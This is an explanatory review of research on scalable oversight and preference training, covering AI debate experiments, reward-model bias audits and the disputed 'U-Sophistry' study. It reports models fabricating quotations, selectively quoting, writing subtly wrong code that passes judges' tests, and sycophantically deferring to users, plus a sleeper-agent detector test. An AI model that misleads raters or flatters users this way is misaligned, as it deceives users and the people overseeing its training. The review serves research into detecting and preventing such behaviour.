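*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges chose the correct answer more often when the debating models were more persuasive. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but they couldn't. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The models could quote from the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Debates between two models and consultations with one model both ran for three rounds, with the same total word limit.

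People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. The main test used 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 judgements. Letting judges question the models made no significant difference, which slightly weakens the hope that a crowdworker who talks with a model will catch errors that an annotator reading a transcript would miss.

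Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong judgements. With a single adviser, 74% of the errors happened partly because the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence out of a model arguing for the wrong answer. Judges went along with an adviser that had no plausible evidence in only 14%. The wrong advisers mostly succeeded by quoting real passages and leaving out the ones that would have undermined their case. In debates, the most common problem was that the model with the right answer had picked poor quotations.

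Pooling several people's verdicts on a question improved accuracy under every arrangement, by up to 10 percentage points, so some of the judges' errors were individual slips. This matters for the stronger claim that persuasive wrong answers are rewarded more than correct ones, because that would require raters to err in the same direction.

### Selecting for persuasion

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to make the models more persuasive. A model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and another language model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. The selecting model didn't have the story, so it rewarded expected approval and could not directly reward truth.

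Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive models. Every model argued better for right answers than for wrong ones, and the more persuasive models had a larger advantage. With a single adviser instead of debaters, selecting for persuasiveness lowered the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers, so selection has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

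The debate result is the strongest counterexample to the idea that rewarding persuasion must harm truth, but the judges in these comparisons were language models. The check with people covered only 519 judgements of exchanges involving two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. People judged those debates less accurately than debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4-Turbo. That agrees with the main result, but a weaker model may also be worse at finding evidence in a story. The two weaker models did about equally well with people, even though language-model judges rated them far apart, which suggests that people and models find different things persuasive.

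The result also depends on several conditions, probably most of all on the verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them, language-model judges did worse, because a model arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges did best with quotations and no arguments. Among the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Without a check like this, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell.

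Each debater also faced an equally capable opponent that had read the same text. The judges couldn't read the story but could follow an argument about it, whereas someone judging an argument in advanced chemistry may also lack the skill to follow it. The debaters were models that leaned towards honesty and often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts and choose ambiguous wrong answers to make them concede less. Earlier attempts at debate had gone less well. Quanta Magazine describes a 2022 study in which reading arguments for different answers didn't improve people's scores on a hard multiple-choice test.

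Ordinary preference training meets few of these conditions. Raters compare two answers, but both usually come from the same model, neither rebuts the other, and both may contain the same mistake. A user talking to a chatbot is even more like the judge with a single adviser, the setup in which selecting for persuasion did harm.

### Judges who already hold an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong views, whereas Khan's judges had no reason to care about the plot of an obscure story. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Each judge marked a factual claim as true or false, discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o over three rounds, and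 then judged it again. The researchers told the model in its prompt that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty", and gave it misinformation sources to cite in support of false positions.

This is an unusually direct measure of who wins when a person and a model disagree. The table covers the 448 sessions with a single adviser.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser's position | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
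|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in about 51% of sessions when a wrong adviser disputed it. About 10% abandoned a right answer even when the adviser agreed with it, so the wrong adviser's disagreement seems to account for about 40 of those 51 percentage points. Correct advisers were more persuasive and persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong.

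In the earlier calculation, which used invented rewards, defending an answer earned more than conceding only if the defence succeeded more than about 71% of the time. At the success rates in this experiment, an adviser would gain by defending right answers and lose by defending wrong ones, which is what a developer would want. But under the more lenient scoring of failed defences, the threshold is 50%, and defending a wrong answer also earns slightly more than conceding. So although right answers had a large advantage in this experiment, that alone doesn't determine what training would reward.

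Judges with mainstream views were easier to mislead than sceptics. A wrong adviser talked mainstream judges out of a right answer in about 60% of sessions, compared with 39% for sceptics. Single advisers also raised the confidence of mainstream judges who stayed wrong by 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points after a debate.

Overall, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Judges with mainstream beliefs got most of the benefit of debate. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over a single adviser was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

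The comparison has a serious problem, though. The debates came second, so the judges had already had practice, and Rahman and colleagues picked the 51 debate judges from the original 68 for thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning. Before hearing any arguments, those 51 were about as accurate as the full group, which is mildly reassuring, but people chosen for careful reasoning may well handle misleading arguments better. Some of debate's apparent advantage probably comes from this selection. It doesn't affect the figures in the table, which cover only single-adviser sessions.

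### Letting the advisers agree

Debaters have to defend their answers even after hearing a better argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. It used expert-level questions on which two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. Over up to five rounds, each model read the other's reasoning, listed the points where they disagreed, and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model, rather than a person, then judged the outcome.

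The judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions and 49.2% after debates, averaged over 12 combinations of judge, advisers and question set. One of the two answers was always correct, so a judge picking at random would do about as well as the judges did after debates. Judges who saw two independent explanations without rebuttals were right 57.0% of the time. Debate helped Khan's judges, who lacked a text, but not these judges, who lacked the ability to solve the problems. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges, debate did slightly better than discussion.

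The weak judges deserve little credit for finding the correct answers. The two advisers ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judge whose choices the researchers tallied accepted the agreed answer almost every time. Whether the final answer was correct therefore depended almost entirely on which adviser gave way. On one set of very hard questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 almost always reached agreement, yet the judges were right only about 38% of the time. Roughly six in ten discussions thus ended with both models on a wrong answer, which a rater who takes agreement as a sign of correctness would approve.

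Jiang and colleagues also tested selection for persuasion. One adviser wrote up to four versions of each message, and the opposing model, told to ignore whether they were true, chose the most convincing. On 126 science questions, the judge got 85 right without this selection and between 84 and 90 with it. A difference of five questions could easily be chance. Choosing among four messages is also fairly mild selection, and the messages had to persuade another capable model before they reached the judge. At most, this suggests that a little selection for persuasion does little harm when the audience can follow the reasoning.

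### How these judges differ from commercial raters

The people in these experiments were generally asked only to find the right answer. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of their 30 initial judges, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The participants in the false-trust experiment had a stake in being correct. Commercial annotators instead follow the developer's instructions, which may put helpfulness first, as InstructGPT's did. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues looks most like commercial annotation, and it is also the one in which people missed most of the errors.

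Other differences point the opposite way. Khan's judges couldn't read the story, and Rahman's had to rely on what the models told them, while an annotator with enough time can look things up. Rahman's judges also spent only about 11 minutes on each claim and never had to act on their conclusion, so they couldn't discover a mistake the way end users can.

Experiments that assign the adviser a position are harder to interpret. A judge has good reason to distrust an adviser that is wrong half the time. A commercial model is right much more often on everyday questions, so a rater who has learned to trust it may miss its occasional errors. A model may also be more convincing when it wasn't told to take the wrong side. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which models argued more effectively for answers they already favoured, which would include wrong answers they weren't told to defend.

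Finally, these experiments measure whether people accept an answer, but the effect of preference training also depends on how they rate the model afterwards. None of the experiments compared how people rate a model when it admits an error with how they rate it when it successfully defends the error. Without that comparison, even a precise estimate of how often people give way can't establish whether training would favour the defence.

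## Audits of preference labels and reward models

A reward model is much easier to test than a person. Researchers can write two answers that differ in one respect, score both with the reward model, and repeat this for thousands of questions, without training a language model or hiring judges. Training pushes a language model towards answers that score higher, so these tests can reveal a bad incentive before anyone uses the reward model in training.

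### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model favours confident wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a simple template for this. Applied to the question of which planet is nearest to Earth on average, it gives this pair:

- "The answer is Mercury."
- "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Mercury."

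The direct and hedged Mercury answers name the same planet, so any difference in their scores comes from the hedge. Applying the same template to Venus gives two wrong answers, one direct and one hedged. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of answering the question should rank direct Mercury first, then hedged Mercury, hedged Venus, and direct Venus. If direct Venus outscores hedged Mercury, the reward model gives a higher score to a confident error than to a hedged correct answer.

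Features like flattery and jargon need more rewriting, which can accidentally change other things. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that side effects of rewriting, such as smoother prose, would be present in both. In one of their examples, neither answer is false, but the plain one says that research has found several health benefits of exercise, while the flattering one begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

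### What raters' labels rewarded

An auditor of existing preference labels can't edit the answers that were compared, so they have to look for patterns in the labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula similar to the Bradley-Terry model, in which a reply's chance of winning depends on a weighted sum of these differences. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

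No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24, roughly half the gap in the earlier example of a model that learned to concede. Matching the user's beliefs and biases improved a reply's chances and was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Being truthful also helped. The researchers' own summary of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* lists assertiveness among the predictors too.

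These raters wrote the prompts themselves, so "the user's beliefs" were their own. The truthfulness labels are less reliable, because GPT-4 may have missed some of the same convincing errors as the raters.

Sharma and colleagues then tested convincing errors directly, using prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. For each misconception, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argues for the misconception. To make the sycophantic answer as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that an earlier Anthropic reward model scored highest.

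The reward model for Claude 2, trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, preferred the sycophantic answer to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The comparison was somewhat unfair because only the sycophantic answers had gone through that selection. Still, the large difference between the results for bare and explained corrections suggests that a correct answer also needs a good argument to score well.

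Crowdworkers also compared the explained corrections with the sycophantic answers, without internet access. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had only read the user's message and didn't necessarily share the user's belief, so they had to be convinced by the sycophantic answer's argument to prefer it. The comparison therefore tests wrongful persuasion as well as sycophancy.

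Another experiment in the same paper comes closest to the stronger form of the claim, that a persuasive wrong answer outscores a correct one. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers per misconception, and the Claude 2 reward model picked the one it scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer failed to correct the user about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have failed about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

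This is a deliberately hard case, and the truthful answers from a model trying to be sycophantic may have been poor. Even here, selection reduced sycophancy overall. When an ordinary model wrote the answers, using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 made the response less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But two kinds of sycophancy, biased feedback and repeating users' mistakes, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Agreement is only one of many features that raise the reward model's score, so its effect depends on how else the answers differ.

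### Confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects reward models when the answer itself doesn't change. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models in which one answer in each pair is better, and added a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each answer. The two models they examined most closely consistently scored the high-confidence copy of an answer higher than the low-confidence copy, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its pair. When the worse answer had the high confidence score and the better answer the low one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without confidence scores.

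Fein and colleagues found a similar preference in five newer reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, the successor to that test. On questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. This resembles the human bias towards assertive answers, but here the direct and hedged answers are known to have the same content.

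The preference for confidence is somewhat related to correctness. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and checked which label scored best. In four of the five reward models, the preferred label tended to be higher on questions where the model could pick out the correct answer, with correlations from 0.07 to 0.35. The correlation was practically zero in the fifth, an older model based on DeBERTa.

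Length has a less predictable effect. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, as people often assume reward models do. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, favoured short answers too much and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Making a defence of a mistake longer therefore won't necessarily raise its score.

### Agreement with the user

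To measure agreement, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so there was no good reason for it to favor a user's wrong answer. The table gives the share of these questions on which each model preferred the user's answer once the suggestion was added.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
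|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Every model sometimes demoted a correct answer it had ranked first, though how often varied widely. Deference doesn't explain all of these changes. When the user suggested the correct answer, DeBERTa should always have kept it first but did so only 60% of the time, so changing the prompt seems to have been enough to disrupt its ranking. The AllenAI model's changes look more like deference, since it nearly always ranked the user's answer first when that answer was correct and usually did so even when it was wrong.

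Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' choices with the majority of three human judgements on 100 pairs of responses for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across the features, the models' choices differed from the majority's 39.4% of the time. In these pairs, people were slightly less likely to choose a response that had the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (a correlation of 0.36).

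The training labels may be part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data used to train these reward models, annotators chose the answer in list form 65.5% of the time when only one was in that form, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. A reward model can learn to treat such features as signs of quality even where they are not.

Flattery was an exception. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Language models acting as judges, which developers increasingly use in place of human raters, chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time. The prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so the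 result concerns tone and agreement more than factual error.

Written principles don't necessarily remove the incentive either. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave, into 329 separately scored criteria. They had three open models rank answers using the constitution as a guide, then fitted a weight to each of the 89 criteria that mattered most in their experiments. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, its weight was positive in the rankings from Google's Gemma 3, close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Because the rankings came from AI models, the result isn't direct evidence about human raters, but it shows that a judge can reward something its instructions discourage.

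### Repairing the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to stop paying for unearned confidence. One fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer, and then adjusts that score:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence ranges from 0 to 1, and the running average tracks recent scores. Stating high confidence raises the reward for an answer with an above-average score and lowers it for one with a below-average score. Both methods improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, with little or no loss of accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first method reduced Llama 3's calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary training.

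Neither method needs to know which answers are true, which makes them easier to apply but limits what they can fix. In the earlier example, the wrong answer Venus scored 2.0 and the correct answer Mercury 1.2. If the running average is 1.0 and the model states 90% confidence in both, the adjusted rewards are 2.8 and 1.36, so the correction widens the wrong answer's lead. The correction works when the reward model usually scores good answers above bad ones, but it adds a bonus for confidence to a persuasive error that the reward model already scores too highly.

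Fein and colleagues instead edited reward models' activations, the numbers a model computes from a text just before scoring it. They averaged these numbers separately for hedged and direct answers, and took the difference as a direction that represents hedging. Removing the part of each new activation that lies along this direction greatly reduced the penalty for uncertainty. Afterwards, the models scored direct wording higher on questions they ranked correctly and hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong, which is roughly what a developer would want. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

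The same method couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm. This fits the earlier evidence that deference to users and openness to good evidence are hard to separate inside language models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer showed an unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did, so the extra training pushed them further from human preferences. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a developer who wants accurate answers may not want a reward model to choose flattering answers as often as people do.

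Gaebler and colleagues' separate weights make repair more direct, because a developer can see the positive weight on sycophancy and change it. They used the modified rewards to select answers for fine-tuning, then measured how much a model's rating of a text changed when the user claimed to like or dislike it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy made this change much smaller in all three models. The effect carried over from poems and mathematics solutions to arguments, which were not in the training data. They got similar results when they fitted a version that prevented undesirable behaviours from receiving positive weights and desirable ones from receiving negative weights.

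A sign constraint only helps if the grader scores the behaviour correctly. To detect sycophancy, the grader compared an answer with the model's answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. This is a sensible test for agreement, but it wouldn't catch a model that gives the same persuasive wrong answer whatever the user thinks. The rubric also includes a criterion for overstating certainty, but a grader that judges the wrong answer to be correct may not mark it down for this. Gaebler and colleagues selected from fixed sets of answers, so they didn't test whether a model would learn to exploit the rubric during full reinforcement learning.

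### When one repair creates another problem

Removing one bias can push a model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and penalized every token (a word or piece of a word) in its answers. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and how often it gave in to users showed no statistically significant change.

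A likely reason is that hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and the reward model already favoured answers without them. The version trained without a length penalty stayed at the starting model's levels of confidence and accuracy, even though its training used one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to penalise uncertainty. A bias in the reward model evidently doesn't always show up in the trained model. Leng and colleagues, by contrast, found that models stated higher confidence after preference training than before it.

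Lamparth and colleagues also proved that audits cannot always detect this kind of failure. An audit scores a fixed collection of answers, but training changes which answers the model gives, and the result depends on the starting model. If a starting model's confident answers are right as often as its hedged ones, training it with a reward model that still rewards confidence makes it sound surer without making it less accurate. If its confident answers are wrong more often, the same reward model lowers its accuracy. The audit gives the same result in both cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the collection.

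Fein and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model on at least two different starting models, using best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to establish that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. The 30 include their own method, which in a new test improved results for four of five reward models and worsened results for the fifth.

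Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) partly met this standard in *BIASREDUCER*. Their method corrects several biases at once and selects the corrections to suit each new dataset. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy on three bias tests by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. They then used an edited reward model for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, and a separate language model judged the resulting answers less wordy and less sycophantic, with similar quality. The evaluation did not measure stated confidence, which rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

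### Defending an error after pushback

None of these audits tests cases where the model has made a mistake and the user correctly objects. Such a test would be easy to build. The prompt would contain a question, the model's wrong answer and the user's objection, and the reward model would score one reply that admits the error and another that defends it skilfully. A search found no audit of this kind, though one may exist. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their audit covers only single questions and that longer conversations could be especially revealing about sycophancy.

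Two related studies involve pushback but test language models rather than reward models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that giving up an answer after an objection was largely absent from models trained only to continue text, but present in every version with further training. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) had language models weigh an original answer against a user's rebuttal, and found the largest net gain in accuracy, 24.6%, when the model acted as a judge outside the conversation. This is mildly encouraging for training that relies on AI judges, but the judge compared the original answer with the rebuttal, not a reply admitting an error with a reply defending the answer.

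The existing audits don't establish how reward models score disputes in which the user is right, because their findings imply opposite predictions. In Sharma and colleagues' misconception test, the wrong answer also agreed with the user, so a reward model that favours agreement would score it higher. When the user is right, a preference for agreement favours admitting the error, while a preference for confidence may favour defending it. Which preference has the larger effect probably depends on how the reward model was trained and how good the defence is.

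Fein and colleagues' results suggest that reward models often prefer an admission of error to a defence of the wrong answer on easy questions. When the user named the right answer, the four newer reward models preferred it 84% to nearly 100% of the time. But the reward models could already answer these questions, and the competing wrong answers came without a persuasive argument. The responding model also had not given a wrong answer earlier in the conversation, so giving the right one didn't require admitting an error. On harder questions, a skilful defence may do better, as the convincing sycophantic answers did against explained corrections of the hardest misconceptions.

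## Training on ordinary preference data: the main experiment and its failed replication

To test whether training on a reward model's scores produces answers that fool people, researchers have to train a model and show human judges its answers from before and after training. An audit of the reward model can't establish this. Wen and colleagues ran what is still the main experiment on the subject. They call the effect U-Sophistry, with the U standing for "unintended", because earlier researchers had mostly studied models that they had deliberately prompted or trained to mislead.

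Three other researchers later went through the experiment's code. They found that the experiment had rarely given the model enough information to answer correctly, and they got a very different result after fixing this.

### Two tasks and three rewards

In the first task, the model answered questions about passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues reduced each question's four options to two, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a set of difficult coding exercises with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

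The researchers started with two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained each model to imitate example solutions, then applied reinforcement learning.

They tried two reward models for the reading task. They trained the task-specific one on judges' verdicts from Khan and colleagues' debate study, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type in a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one.

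The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the second task, so they wrote a rule that imitates human judges. In a pilot, people had mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The rule therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between judges (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

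Only the general reward came from ordinary preference pairs. The task-specific reward model learned from verdicts on single arguments, and the programming reward used no human labels.

### The judges

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people on the freelance site Upwork to judge the reading answers. After a practice round they kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who accepted any argument the model generated. The remaining judges were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 recruits, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering.

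Judges on the reading task had the full passage but only three minutes, far too little time to read it all, so they had to search for the relevant part. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Judges on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. No judge saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

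Programming judges earned between $1 and $9 per verdict, depending on their accuracy and stated confidence. Claiming certainty paid $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, while claiming 75% confidence paid $4 or $2. Claiming certainty therefore paid more on average whenever a judge had more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

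These judges had better conditions in one respect than many commercial raters, because they earned more for being right and nobody told them to put helpfulness first.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

After training, judges accepted the model's answers more often in all three settings, but its accuracy barely improved. In the table, approval is the share of all answers that judges accepted, and the error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong.

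| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, judges were wrong about which of two answers was correct 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

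Theory alone left open whether approval rises because judges accept more wrong answers or because they reject fewer correct ones. A rough calculation from these figures shows that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers in every setting. If accuracy had stayed exactly the same, the share of programs that were wrong but accepted would have risen by about 14 percentage points, and the share that were right but rejected would not have changed. With the general reading reward, the share of answers that were wrong but accepted would have risen by about 8 points, and the share that were right but rejected would have fallen by 1. With the task-specific reward, these shares would have risen by about 11 and 5 points, so the judges also rejected more correct answers.

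The false positive rate covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise can't come from the model failing on different questions. In programming, though, a program that fails one test out of 34 counts as wrong, so judges might have accepted more wrong programs because training had turned badly broken ones into nearly correct ones. In some of the published examples, the opposite happened. One program from the trained model passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried.

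Error rates rose for most judges, so a few gullible ones don't explain the results. The share was 76% with the general reward, 71% with the task-specific reward and 90% in programming, though the programming figure represents only ten people. The judges didn't put in less effort either. Reading judges used their full three minutes both times, and programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

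In a control run, the researchers rewarded answers for actually being correct and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. In the reading task, the explanations became generally unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and judges often chose "not sure". So reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make wrong answers persuasive, and its effect here depended heavily on the choice of reward.

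### How the wrong answers became convincing

Both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence in the reading task, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. The starting model's quotations were sometimes nonsense, and some of them supported the other answer. In one example, the question was what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model defended the wrong option with an invented quotation full of figures about what open access would add to the British and Australian economies. A judge accepted the answer, citing the statistics.

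Some arguments quoted the passage accurately but selectively, as the wrong advisers in Khan and colleagues' experiment did. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent than the starting model's, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, making the mistake obvious. Training removed many of these signs of error without making the answers more accurate.

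In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, even though training had never used those tests. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on running tests. They were also less likely to contain the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

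Training rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and programs that pass easy tests also tend to pass the tests a hurried person writes, so all of this could happen without the model intending it.

A detector for deliberately trained deception did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two-test reward. Wen and colleagues adapted the detector, which reads a model's internal activations. It scored 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs when a secret trigger appears. The score is the chance of ranking a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%.

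### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and ended up questioning it. When they ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. But they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers, which a model that was using the story would not do. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

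The code contained two likely causes. First, training cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. It wasn't for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o could answer 92–95% of the questions from the full stories, so its judgments are probably reliable enough for this purpose.

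The second problem was that the reward models were not given the story. They received only the question, the two options, and the model's answer with its argument. They therefore had no way to distinguish an invented quotation from a real one, and could only score how plausible the answer and argument sounded.

The first problem left little room for improvement. A model that guesses on 86.4% of questions and answers the rest perfectly gets about 57% right, and the original model started at about 52%. The 57% limit is approximate, because some wrong options are implausible even without the story. In Khan and colleagues' study, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy also rose in Wen and colleagues' own control run, so the model could apparently learn something about correctness when rewarded for it. But a large gain was never possible if the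 control used the same shortened stories, so the lack of improvement in the main runs is weak evidence about preference training in general.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the general-reward setup. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts. They also asked the policy to reason before answering instead of justifying an answer it had already given, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to resemble Khan and colleagues'. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas the original model had finished at about 50%.

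### The reply, and the limits of the repair

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong, an online forum. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and that the flaws were "an intrinsic part of the design". They still regard the effect on human judges as unintended, because they had not prompted the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. On the shortened stories, they said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have the same problem.

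The argument about the reward model has some merit, because raters do approve answers they can't check, and a reward model trained on their choices inherits that weakness. But even a hurried rater can search an article for a suspicious quotation, as the reading judges could in this experiment. Khan and colleagues' judges, whom Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, at least had verified quotations. The reward model had no such check, so it did not directly penalize invented evidence.

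Shortening the stories is harder to defend. A rater's lack of time is a reason to limit the text given to the reward model, but not the text given to the answering model. Software may often cut off long texts, but a developer who noticed that this made most of the questions unanswerable would presumably fix it.

Chandna and colleagues also object that the original paper calls its setup a standard pipeline and mentions neither limitation. The objection is slightly unfair about the reward model, since an appendix table lists its inputs and the passage isn't among them. But the table doesn't mention that the policy received a shortened story, so few readers could have worked out the problem.

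The critique is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, though it was the most relevant one, as only it used ordinary preference pairs. They didn't rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward, but its results are at least as doubtful, because that reward model had the same blind spot during both its own training and the policy's.

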